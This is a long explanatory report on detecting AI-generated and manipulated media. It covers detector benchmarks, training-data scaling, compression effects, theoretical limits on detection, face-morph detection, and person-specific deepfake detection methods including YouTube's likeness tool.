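| DDA | Visual | 37.7% | 8.5% |
| Veritas++ | Forensic multimodal | 35.3% | 3.1% |
| FakeVLM | Forensic multimodal | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | General-purpose | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose | 57.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General-purpose | 60.0% | 1.6% |

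The detector PE-518 had averaged 95% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on fakes and on genuine photos) over eight earlier benchmarks, but in this test it scored 61%. Of the 600 AI images, 222 were each classified as real by at least three-quarters of the 24 systems.

Among systems with a false alarm rate below 2%, Gemini caught the most AI images. It wrongly flagged ten of 638 real photos (1.6%), so its true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 3%. General-purpose models can also use information about the event shown. Kimi rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. This is useful for checking news, but may help less with events that happened after the model's training. Yu and colleagues add that some models may already have been exposed to the circulating images.

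Combining systems helps only sometimes. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 AI images that every visual detector missed, and B-Free caught 79 AI images that Gemini missed. But if an image is flagged whenever either of two systems flags it, the pair makes every false alarm that either system makes. Only 35 of the 80 pairings of a visual detector with a general-purpose model had better balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

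### Does more variety in training close the gap?

If detectors fail on unseen generators, developers can train them on many more generators. *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of Technology Sydney and Google DeepMind, measured how much this helps. The researchers built ScaleDF, a dataset of 8.8 million fake face images from 102 generation methods and 5.8 million real ones from 51 datasets. They trained the same kind of network many times on random selections of 11 to 64 methods, and tested it on six older benchmarks and on held-out methods from ScaleDF.

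The average error followed a power law:

1 − AUC = 0.618 × N^(−0.375)

N is the number of generation methods in the training data. The error is the chance that the detector scores a random genuine image above a random fake. With all 88 training methods, the formula gives an error of 0.115, close to the measured 0.114.

Under a power law with an exponent of 0.375, each halving of the error takes about 6.3 times as many methods. Wang and colleagues estimate that an AUC of 0.95 would need about 700 methods. Their published constants, which are rounded, give about 800, and roughly 60,000 for an AUC of 0.99. The power law fits very well within the range they tested, and the error showed no sign of levelling off, so a developer can reasonably expect the next few dozen methods to help.

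The curve is a less reliable guide to future generators because it describes average error on a fixed group of tests, mostly older benchmarks, which the next generator may not resemble. When Wang and colleagues removed FaceForensics++ (one real dataset and four forgery methods) from the training data, the AUC on Celeb-DF, an older face-swap benchmark, fell from 0.915 to 0.868, while results on newer benchmarks hardly changed. The many methods left in the training data did not make up for the loss of four relevant ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors like theirs may fail on completely different future fakes, and they warn that the curve's constants depend on their network and data.

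A detector with an AUC of 0.95 would also miss many fakes if false alarms had to be rare. If the scores of fake and genuine items follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch half of the fakes at a 1% false alarm rate, while a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would catch about 83%.

In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) used images from far more generators, 4,803 in all. Nearly all were variants of latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. With the number of training images held fixed, detection improved as they added models, even for GANs, but the gains began to flatten after about 1,000 models. Their best detector was 89% accurate on 21 unseen generators, but they consider its error rates still too high for many critical uses.

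This flattening is compatible with the power law because the two studies count different things. Wang and colleagues' methods include face swaps, talking heads and several families of generator, whereas thousands of Park and Owens's models are closely related. In Park and Owens's tests, 19 hand-picked models of varied design were about as useful for training as 4,763 diffusion models. A developer should therefore look for generators that differ from those already collected.

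Simply adding images helps much less. When Wang and colleagues kept every method but cut the number of fake images to a tenth, the AUC fell only from 0.886 to 0.876. In *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), adding about 14 million ScaleDF images to 2.3 million existing ones lowered a detector's AUC on deepfakes by 4.9%.

Variety among the real images may matter even more than variety among the fakes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the error fell faster with the number of real datasets than with the number of fake methods, and halving it took about 4.3 times as many real datasets. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a detector trained on 25,000 real ScaleDF images and on fakes made by blending each real image with itself. It reached an average AUC of 0.913 without training on any deepfake generator's output. SelfMAD uses the same idea for morphs. Self-blending should work best for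 detecting fakes that paste one face onto another, since a fully generated picture has no pasted edge.

### Resizing, compression and reposting

AI-generated images online are almost never the exact files the generators produced, as *REALIS* (2026) points out. People crop, filter and screenshot them, and apps resize and compress them at each step. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones. Resizing computes new pixels from their neighbours. Both damage the faint textures that many detectors rely on. NPR, for example, uses the relationships between neighbouring pixels that generators leave when they enlarge an image. It was the best detector of GPT-Image-2 pictures in *TextRich* (2026), but JPEG compression severely reduced the share it detected.

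Compression can also mislead a detector during training. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that scores on GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images, partly reflected differences in compression and resolution between its real and generated images. A detector that learns to associate JPEG traces with real photos will do very well on such a benchmark but will accept a fake saved as a JPEG.

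Sharing on social media can make AI-generated videos much harder to detect. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that multimodal models specially trained to detect generated video caught 46% of fake crisis videos on average. After simulated social media sharing, they caught only 1.4%, because they classified almost every video as real.

Detectors perform better when trained on damaged images. In Wang and colleagues' study, randomly compressing the training images raised the average AUC from 0.818 to 0.878. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes training a detector on clean and damaged versions of the same image together. This raised accuracy on JPEG-compressed images by 16 to 18 percentage points and lowered it on clean images by 0.9 points. Such training can teach a detector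 to use clues that survive damage, but it can't restore information that compression has removed.

Reposting also adds subtitles, stickers, watermarks and scrolling comments. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, gathered clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms with these additions intact. They report that detectors with 99% accuracy on FaceForensics++ drop to 68% on real-world deepfakes.

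The surroundings of an image can help some detectors and hurt others. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 126 images in posts or collages, using both the whole file and a crop of the picture itself. Cropping raised the share caught by AIDE from 12% to 35%, presumably because the fake then filled more of its input. The share caught by general-purpose models fell by 12.8 percentage points on average, and by 45 points on the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. GPT-5.6-sol classified a picture of a train as fake when it carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but as real once the watermark was gone. Forgers can also crop out such signs, and platforms often remove the hidden data that records a file's origin.

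### What counts as AI-generated?

A morph is fairly easy to define, since a photo either blends different people or it doesn't. "AI-generated" is harder to define because it describes how someone made a file, and many ordinary files now involve some AI. A phone may merge several exposures and remove noise with a neural network before its owner sees the photo. An editing app can erase a passer-by and generate the missing background.

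Researchers define fake media differently. Chandra and colleagues label an item fake if any part of it comes from AI. They label a photo with a sticker or added text real, and one with a sign altered in Photoshop "unknown" unless there is evidence of AI. Face swaps and face morphs are labeled fake if made in 2023 or later and unknown if older, on the grounds that most recent swaps use AI. A film dubbed into another language is labeled real, but it is labeled fake if the actor's lips are changed to match.

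Yu and colleagues asked general-purpose models to count an image as positive if AI had generated, edited or enhanced it. Yang and colleagues treat skin smoothing and eye enlargement as ordinary processing that a detector should tolerate, but count changes to age or hair colour as forgery. Changing what counts as positive changes a detector's error rates even if the detector stays the same, so the results of these tests aren't strictly comparable.

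None of these definitions corresponds exactly to deception. A genuine photo with a false date can mislead people, and an AI-sharpened photo may show what really happened. A small edit can matter a great deal even if most of the image is still genuine. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, someone edited two parked vehicles out of a photo and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edit. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both versions.

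### How this compares with morphs

Detectors of face morphs and detectors of AI-generated media fail in much the same way on generators they weren't trained on. MixFaceNet performed close to chance on Greedy-DiM's morphs, and so did most of the published detectors on the generators in AIGI-26. Average scores in both fields also hide large differences between generators, and a forger can choose the one that best evades detection. Retraining helps once examples of a new generator's output exist, but some theorists argue that better generators will eventually defeat any detector.

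Passport photos show the applicant facing the camera against a plain background, and the passport office sets the file's size and quality. The office can therefore test a detector on photos like those it will receive, although printing and scanning still make detection harder. A platform receives pictures of every subject, after an unknown number of edits and resaves. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), a competition with images from 42 generators, includes 36 transformations, but these are only some of the changes a file can undergo.

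Morph detectors also look for only one kind of fraud. A morph must resemble two people, so it can't match either of them perfectly, whatever tool made it. A generated picture of a fictional flood has no such constraint. A general-purpose model with information about whether the flood happened can check the picture against it, but only for events that left a record.

A passport office can also ask a flagged applicant for a new photo, but a platform usually can't ask an anonymous user to prove that a picture is real. The platform's reviewers may have only the picture and a detector's score. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends detectors as a last resort for media without a signed record, watermark or fingerprint. It also treats detectors as the main defence against people who make fakes with open-source or custom models, since those people can avoid adding such marks.

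## The argument that detection must fail as generators improve

Retraining restores much of a detector's accuracy once examples of a new generator's output exist. But *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that no amount of retraining can raise a detector's performance above a certain limit, and that this limit falls as generated text becomes more like genuine text. The argument uses nothing specific to language, so it applies equally to photos, sound and video.

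### The bound

People write each possible text with some probability, and a generator produces it with its own probability. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any group of texts. If 70% of generated texts but only 20% of human ones belong to some group, and no other group has a bigger gap, TV is 0.5. TV is 0 for a generator that imitates people perfectly and 1 for a generator that only produces texts no person would write.

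A detector with a fixed threshold flags one such group. The share of fakes it catches, minus the share of genuine items it flags, is therefore at most TV. Lowering the threshold traces out a curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of fakes caught on the vertical axis, and AUC is the area under this curve. At best, the curve starts at a height of TV, climbs one point for each extra point of false alarms, and reaches 100% when the false alarm rate is 1 − TV. The area above it is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides both measure 1 − TV. So

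AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

*Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) gives a related limit, using video as an example. The lowest possible error rate on an equal mix of genuine and generated items is (1 − TV)/2. The table shows the results of both formulas, and the last column is TV plus a 1% false alarm rate.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Lowest error on an equal mix | Most fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
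|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 1% |

A total variation distance (TV) of 0.5 allows a respectable AUC of up to 0.875, but at a 1% false alarm rate even the best detector would miss about half of the fakes. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues give this example for plagiarism detection, where a false alarm means accusing an innocent student.

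These figures are upper bounds, and even the best detector may fall short of them. For example, if its scores for genuine and fake items follow two bell curves of equal width and TV is 0.5, its AUC is 0.83. But Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case in which the best detector reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter bound based on TV alone could hold for every generator.

### Is the distance shrinking?

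The bound is a theorem, but the prediction that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better generators have a smaller TV. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with two experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned an artificial language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and larger networks had a smaller TV. The second compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers can't calculate TV for whole texts because there are too many possible texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. TV measured this way also fell as the model grew.

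The GPT-2 experiment is weak evidence because it sorts words into five groups, which discards most of the information in a text. Discarding information can lower TV but never raise it, so two collections of texts could look alike as sequences of groups and still differ almost completely in their words.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) found that the estimated AUC of the best possible detector depends heavily on how much text is compared at a time. It was 0.58 when they compared human and generated passages word by word, and 0.97 when they compared six-word sequences. This probably exaggerates the difference, since they used only about 500 passages of each kind from each source, and most six-word sequences would occur in only the human or only the generated passages by chance. They also doubt that a model could ever match human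 writing exactly, because people write in such varied ways.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues have raised another objection. Generators choose their outputs with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. A generator can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so the true TV is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector can't exploit this without the seed, and they prove that the bound rises only negligibly for any detector that runs in a reasonable time. Their reply seems right, since a forger can pick a random seed.

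### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine many items from one source, because small differences add up. Suppose that half of genuine posts have some trait, compared with 60% of generated ones, and that posts differ in no other way. TV is then 0.1, and a detector that sees a single post does little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. With 100 independent posts from one account, it can count how many have the trait, which raises its AUC to about 0.92. With 400 posts, the AUC is about 0.998, and the detector catches about 95% of the fake accounts at a 1% false alarm rate.

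In general, the number of samples needed for a given AUC grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance between genuine and generated content requires about four times as many samples. For any TV above zero, some number of samples is enough to reach that AUC.

Their experiments support this. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source together instead of one. Detectors also improved with longer texts, even after software had paraphrased them, though paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%.

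The samples have to come from the same source and be reasonably independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to samples that depend on each other, and the stronger the dependence, the more samples are needed. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so an hour of varied footage is much more useful than a few seconds of one shot. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are also related, that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays to check one, and that a person may write some of a bot account's posts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that anyone investigating a chatbot can prompt it for as many samples as needed, but treats student essays as a hard case.

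A passport office usually has a single photo to examine. A broker who supplies forty morphs made with the same program leaves forty samples, but they help only if investigators already suspect that the applications are connected.

### How much evidence one photo contains

A photo is itself made of many parts, and a detector can combine the evidence from all of them. Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, treated detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that an image came from the distribution of genuine images or from that of a GAN. They assumed that the pixels are independent samples. If TV is at least *d* for each pixel and the image has *n* pixels, the best detector's error is at most

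(1 − d²)^(n/2)

For an image with a million pixels and a *d* of 0.01, the error is below one in a billion trillion. With a *d* of 0.001, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.61, which is worse than guessing and so guarantees nothing. Agarwal and Varshney conclude that a GAN would have to be extremely accurate to go undetected at very high resolution.

Real pixels depend heavily on their neighbours, and Agarwal and Varshney acknowledge that assuming independence makes the test easier. If a million-pixel photo contained only as much evidence as 1,000 independent samples, a *d* of 0.01 would give a limit of 0.95, which is also useless. The formula is a good reason to expect larger images to be easier to judge, but it doesn't show how much easier.

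Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, tested how image size and variety affect detection. They trained the same kind of diffusion model on medical scans at three sizes, then trained six detectors on the results. At 32 by 32 pixels most detectors were relatively inaccurate, while at 128 by 128 all six were very accurate. Across 19 collections of tiny images, fakes were easiest to detect in the moderately varied ones. The generator learned very uniform collections almost perfectly, and in very varied ones its mistakes were hard to tell from normal variety, at least for small detectors. Passport portraits are fairly uniform, which may favour the forger, but they are also much larger than any of these images.

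The paper's title refers to its proof that if a generator matches genuine images exactly, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. This case is the last row of the table above, where TV is 0. In the experiments, however, the strongest detector was nearly perfect on most of the collections.

Forgers can also edit a fake after generating it. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) defines a detector's advantage as its average score for genuine images minus its average score for the most successful edited fakes. It proves that the largest advantage any detector can guarantee, however it is trained, equals the smallest TV between genuine and fake images that the allowed edits can achieve.

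Yao separates the limit on detection from a weakness that designers can fix. If a detector reveals detailed scores, an attacker can build a copy of it and adjust fakes until they pass the copy. CLIP-based detectors failed against such attacks in his experiments. Attacks succeeded less often when the detector gave only a yes-or-no result and could abstain. Keeping a detector private makes attacks harder but doesn't change the limit.

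### Failure from training data and failure in principle

The same bound also gives a minimum TV from a detector's error rates. If a detector catches 95% of fakes at a 1% false alarm rate, TV must be at least 0.94. If its equal error rate (EER) is *e*, TV must be at least 1 − 2e. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might succeed on the same images.

This lets us check whether the bound explains why single-image morph detectors fail. On the Greedy-DiM diffusion morphs, MixFaceNet had an EER of 39.7%. If it were the best possible detector, TV would be only about 0.2. But AAW-MAD had an EER of 1.5% on the same set, which implies a TV of about 0.97. That figure is approximate because the test set is small, but the morphs clearly differed from genuine photos in ways that MixFaceNet had not learned to use.

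In NIST's 2020 test, Bologna's detector caught 95% of the morphs made with Bologna's method, which other detectors mostly missed. This implies a total variation distance of at least 0.94 between these morphs and genuine photos, although some of that difference probably came from the photo collections rather than the morphing.

To test the effect of training data directly, *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) trained a detector on every type of morph except one and repeated this for each type. Diffusion morphs were very difficult to detect when the detector hadn't trained on them. In *Greedy-DiM*, detectors were consistent only on the general type of morph they had trained on, and one trained on MIPGAN-II morphs struggled even with those. XSA-MAD later had an EER of 2.9% on MIPGAN-II, so the bound did not cause that failure either.

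The same reasoning applies to AI-generated video. A detector retrained on clips from one new generator had an AUC of 0.96 on Google's Veo 3.1, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.72 between Veo's clips and the real ones in that test.

The recorded failures therefore come mostly from training data. This doesn't refute Sadasivan and colleagues' prediction, which is about generators that don't exist yet. And if a TV of 0.72 is the true value and not just the minimum, it already rules out catching more than 73% of fakes at a 1% false alarm rate.

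The bound may already matter for images that have been printed, scanned or compressed. Processing genuine and fake images in the same way can't increase the total variation distance between them and usually lowers it. But a detector could do worse on scanned photos either because scanning removed evidence or because its training data had too few scanned photos. If a detector trained on many scanned photos still fails, lost evidence is the likelier explanation.

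### What a reference changes

The bound on a single image assumes that the detector has nothing to compare the image with. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) likens judging one essay to verifying an author without enrolment, that is, without earlier samples of the person's writing. Such a detector may represent a language model's writing well but has no information about how this student writes.

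When a detector also has a reference image, its performance is limited by the total variation distance (TV) between genuine pairs and fake pairs. This can't be lower than the TV for single images, because the detector could always ignore the reference, and it can be much higher. A perfectly realistic morph would be a flawless portrait of someone who doesn't exist, so a detector with only that portrait could do no better than guess. With a live photo of the criminal as a reference, the detector could also use the fact that the face in the portrait is only partly the criminal's.

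How much this helps depends on how alike the two people are, because the best possible morph lies halfway between them. Suppose that similarity scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both genuine pairs and morphs, that genuine pairs average 0.9, and that the detector uses only the similarity score. The bell curves and the spread are illustrative assumptions.

| Similarity of the two people | Average score of the best morph | TV | Morphs caught at 1% false alarms |
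|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.79 | 57% |
| 0.6 (look-alikes) | 0.894 | 0.05 | 1.4% |

A better generator can't improve on the best morph, but a better face recognition system can help the detector. A system that halved the spread would raise TV from 0.79 to 0.99 for the dissimilar pair, but only from 0.05 to 0.10 for the look-alikes. Ageing increases the spread and so lowers TV.

Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, showed that forgers can get close to the halfway point between two people's face embeddings. They trained a network to turn the halfway embedding into a picture that looks like one of the two people. On the face recognition model used in training, all of these morphs matched both people, compared with 97.3% of landmark morphs, and their scores were very hard to distinguish from those of genuine pairs. On two models not used in training, only 34%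 and 48% matched both people, fewer than for landmark morphs. A border agency would therefore probably benefit from checking pairs with a second model that forgers can't obtain.

For look-alikes, a detector has to rely on traces in the image. When Di Domenico and colleagues compared four differential detectors, the one that also used such traces was slightly worse on dissimilar faces but held up better as the faces became more alike. Better generators remove those traces, so the original argument again applies almost in full to look-alikes.

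The argument also applies to a fake that imitates only one person, because no geometric constraint prevents a generated portrait from matching that person's genuine photos as well as they match each other.

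## Checking a suspect video against genuine footage of the same person

A fake video is harder to make convincing than a fake portrait, because the person also has to move and sound like themselves. For politicians, actors and others who often appear on camera, a journalist can collect genuine footage and use it as the reference, much as a border gate uses its live photo.

Many deepfake videos combine two people without blending their faces. A face swap puts the target's face on another person, so the movements are that other person's. A puppet-master fake animates the target's face with an actor's expressions and head movements. Lip-syncing changes only the mouth in a genuine video of the target to match new audio, so there is less for a detector to find.

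### A model of how one politician moves

Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, built separate models of Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. Tracking software took 20 measurements in every frame of genuine video. Sixteen were the strengths of facial movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows. The other four were head nodding, head tilting, mouth width and mouth opening. For each ten-second clip, the researchers calculated 190 correlations, one for each pair of measurements, showing how strongly the two rose and fell together. For Obama, one of the most useful was the correlation between nodding and opening the mouth.

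A one-class support vector machine, which needs examples of only one group, drew a boundary around each politician's genuine clips and classified any clip outside it as fake. A classifier trained to separate Obama from random people would have accepted nearly all the lip-synced fakes as genuine, because they resemble Obama far more than they resemble strangers. The training footage ranged from 2.2 hours of usable speech for Warren to 12.5 hours for Obama.

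*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* reports AUCs of 0.95 for face swaps, 0.97 for puppet-master fakes and 0.83 for lip-synced fakes on ten-second clips of Obama. But a threshold that passed only 1% of the face-swapped clips also rejected 39% of his genuine clips, and the corresponding rate for lip-synced clips was 70%. Judging each longer segment by its median clip cut these rates to 4% and 30%, though the 4% is rough because the test had only 12 face-swapped segments.

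The model was trained without any fakes, so every kind of fake was new to it. A detector trained on the manipulated faces in FaceForensics++ had an AUC of 0.84 on the same face swaps and 0.50, no better than guessing, on the lip-synced videos. Agarwal and colleagues later raised their result on lip-synced clips to 0.95 by keeping only the 29 best correlations, but they chose these using samples of the same fakes, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the model detects an unseen method. Heavy compression hardly affected their model, since it measures large movements and ignores fine texture.

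The method performed worse when the setting changed. The researchers had trained the Obama model on his weekly addresses to the camera. When the genuine videos were interviews, in which he looked at the interviewer, paused more and often looked down, the AUC fell to 0.61. Adding interviews to the training data raised it only to 0.82. A model trained on a politician's speeches can therefore misclassify a genuine interview with the same politician as fake.

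*Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) applies this approach to Ukraine's president. According to the paper, collecting hours of video is practical for a few world leaders but not for most people, and mannerisms vary with the occasion. A related model in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* adds gestures and voice but also needs several hours of genuine video.

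### One network for everyone

*ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) uses one network trained on genuine videos of 5,120 people. It can check a video of someone new against a few reference clips, without training a separate model for each person.

ID-Reveal first fits a 3D face model to each frame and reduces the frame to 62 numbers, 40 for the shape of the face, 10 for its expression and 12 for the head's position. A network turns about two seconds of these numbers into an embedding. Training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. During training, a second network produces imitations that combine one person's face shape with another's expressions. The first network is trained to reject them, which pushes it to use movement as well as face shape. To check a suspect clip, ID-Reveal finds the smallest distance between the clip's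 embeddings and those of the reference videos, and flags the clip if that distance exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested ID-Reveal on videos of 28 actors, always using references filmed in a different setting from the suspect clip. The table gives AUCs. "Reenactment" covers fakes that change a person's expressions or lip movements but keep the face. Seferbekov's detector, which won Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, was trained on about 100,000 fakes, mostly face swaps. Appearance and Behavior (A&B) is another detector that uses reference videos.

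| Detector | Face swaps, good quality | Face swaps, heavily compressed | Reenactment, good quality | Reenactment, heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seferbekov | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| A&B | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| ID-Reveal | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Seferbekov's detector was slightly better on the kind of fake it had trained on, but only in good-quality video. ID-Reveal's performance varied far less. A&B shows that a reference isn't enough. The comparison must also use features that survive compression and differ between the real person and the fake.

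*Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022) introduced POI-Forensics, which uses the voice as well as the face. One network embeds the face in each three-second segment of video, and another embeds the sound. Both networks were trained only on genuine videos. The reference is at least ten genuine videos of the person, each about 30 seconds long. Ten such videos give about 100 segments.

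For each suspect segment, the software finds the most similar reference segment. People differ in how consistent they are, so it adjusts the similarity *s* for the individual:

adjusted score = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that the person's genuine segments get when compared with their other videos. A score of −2 means the segment is two standard deviations less similar to the references than the person's genuine segments are on average. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of −1.28 flags 10% of genuine segments and one of −2.33 flags 1%. For each segment, the software calculates one score for the face, one for the voice and one for both together, and uses the lowest. It then averages these lowest scores over the video.

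Across four collections of deepfakes, POI-Forensics had an average AUC of 0.946 on good-quality video and 0.939 after heavy compression. Seferbekov's detector fell from 0.920 to 0.714. But results varied a great deal with what the forger had changed, as tests on part of the data show:

| What is fake | AUC | Fakes caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Face only, with the person's own voice | 0.714 | 37.3% |
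| Face only, with someone else's voice | 0.960 | 94.5% |
| Voice only | 0.909 | 76.6% |
| Face and voice | 0.975 | 95.6% |

Most of the detection came from the voice. On the three kinds of fake with an altered face, the face comparison alone caught only 37% to 47% of them. This matters because a forger can put a genuine recording of the person over an altered video. A 10% false alarm rate is also far too high for screening a platform's uploads, though a newsroom that checks a few clips a week could tolerate it.

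Variety in the reference footage mattered more than its length. With a single reference video, the AUC never exceeded 0.84 however long the video was, while several videos raised it to 0.92. Three seconds of suspect video were enough to detect face swaps perfectly. Longer clips helped with reenacted faces, where the AUC rose from 0.70 with three seconds to about 0.80 with twenty, and then stopped improving.

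Another test used fakes whose pixels had been altered to deceive a different detector. POI-Forensics, using only the face, caught half of them at a 10% false alarm rate. That was the best result of the ten detectors tested, but an attack aimed at POI-Forensics would probably fool it more often.

### What has changed since

*CUPID* (2026) introduces a newer person-specific detector and compares it with POI-Forensics, the only publicly available method of this kind that *CUPID*'s developers could find. Outsiders therefore still have little to test four years after POI-Forensics appeared. *CUPID* uses only the face half of POI-Forensics and describes its results as already accurate, which is generous given the 37% to 47% above.

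The published tests of ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics also use fakes that predate the current generation of video models, such as Veo 3.1. A fully generated clip need not contain an actor's movements. A forger can train a generator on the same public speeches that defenders use as the reference, and in principle it could copy a president's nods and pauses as well as the face. A better generator, by contrast, can't remove the second identity from a morph. Person-specific detectors aren't tied to particular forgery tools, but they work only as long as forgers copy mannerisms badly.

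Legitimate video is becoming synthetic too. Someone may join a video call as a talking avatar of themselves, and the check then has to establish who is controlling the avatar. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) argues that ID-Reveal's 3D face measurements are too coarse to capture the subtle movements needed to identify the controller, and that methods requiring genuine reference video don't work where every video is synthetic.

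### Voices

*Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (2022) checks only the voice. A bank might use speaker verification to check a caller against a stored recording. Software turns the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of each frequency's strength over time, and a network converts the chart into an embedding. If the embedding is too far from those of the claimed speaker's genuine recordings, the software flags the recording as fake. One version is the voice half of POI-Forensics, and a variant adds background noise to the training data.

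Noise makes this method less reliable. When Cozzolino and colleagues added strong noise to the audio of a set of Korean deepfakes, the AUC of POI-Forensics fell from 0.90 to 0.75.

Voice cloning also imitates what the detector measures. SV2TTS, which produced the cloned voices in one of the POI-Forensics test sets, copies a speaker by feeding a speaker-verification embedding into a speech generator. The better such a tool works, the closer its output is to the reference. A new sentence spliced together from genuine recordings would probably pass too, since every word is in the right voice.

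### Text and the provider's records

A short text contains few clues to who wrote it, but companies that run chatbots can keep a different sort of reference. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposes that they store everything their models write. To check a suspect text, a company searches its records for a passage with a very similar meaning. A close match suggests that its model wrote the text. Because the search compares meaning rather than exact words, it can often find a text that someone has reworded.

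This method appears to do worse against repeated paraphrasing. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites an experiment in which five rounds of automatic paraphrasing cut the method's accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the search failed to recognise the same content or the paraphrasing had changed the meaning too much for a match to exist.

Only the company that runs the model can use this method, so it can't detect text from a model that people run on their own computers. A text without a match could also have come from another company's model. The false alarm rate rises as the company stores more text. If a human text has a one in 100 billion chance of matching any stored passage by accident, about 1% of human texts would match something among a billion stored passages, and nearly 10% would among ten billion. A student who asks a chatbot to correct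 an essay's spelling would also leave a near-copy of their own work in the records.

Storing everything also reduces privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. European law gives them a right to have personal data deleted, and every deletion removes a reference.

### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

YouTube's likeness detection tool, built with the talent agency CAA, checks videos on the platform against people's faces. It began as a pilot with celebrities and well-known creators, then opened to members of the YouTube Partner Program in October 2025, to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to all creators aged 18 or over in May (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). In December, YouTube extended it to anyone with an account (Bell, 2026, *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*). This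 includes people without a channel, who can enrol, receive alerts and request removals in the phone app (Prayoga, 2026, *YouTube Perluas Pendeteksi Deepfake, Kini Semua Pengguna Bisa Terlindungi*).

To enrol, a person sends a government-issued photo ID and a short video of their face. YouTube turns this video, along with images from the person's own uploads, into a face embedding, which it calls a template. The system searches each new upload once for enrolled faces. It doesn't search older videos or other platforms, although Priyadarshini (2026), in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*, reported in July that TikTok was trying something similar.

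POI-Forensics flags a clip that resembles the claimed person too little, while YouTube flags a video that resembles an enrolled person. Better generators therefore don't weaken YouTube's matching, because a more convincing deepfake is easier to find. But a match doesn't show whether the video is fake. YouTube warns users that their results may include genuine footage, such as clips from their own videos on other channels. Users then have to pick out the fakes themselves, which they can often do because they remember what they said.

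Wrong matches are a separate problem, which grows with the number of videos uploaded. If a platform received a million new videos a day, each showing one stranger, and wrongly matched strangers one time in 10,000, as many border gates do, every enrolled person would get about 100 wrong matches a day, compared with about one a day at an error rate of one in a million. YouTube's help page gives no error rates, but says the tool is experimental and can miss altered videos.

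The user can ask YouTube to remove a video, file a copyright request if it reuses their footage, or leave it up. YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire, and doesn't grant every removal request. According to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), YouTube said creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal in the tool's first year.

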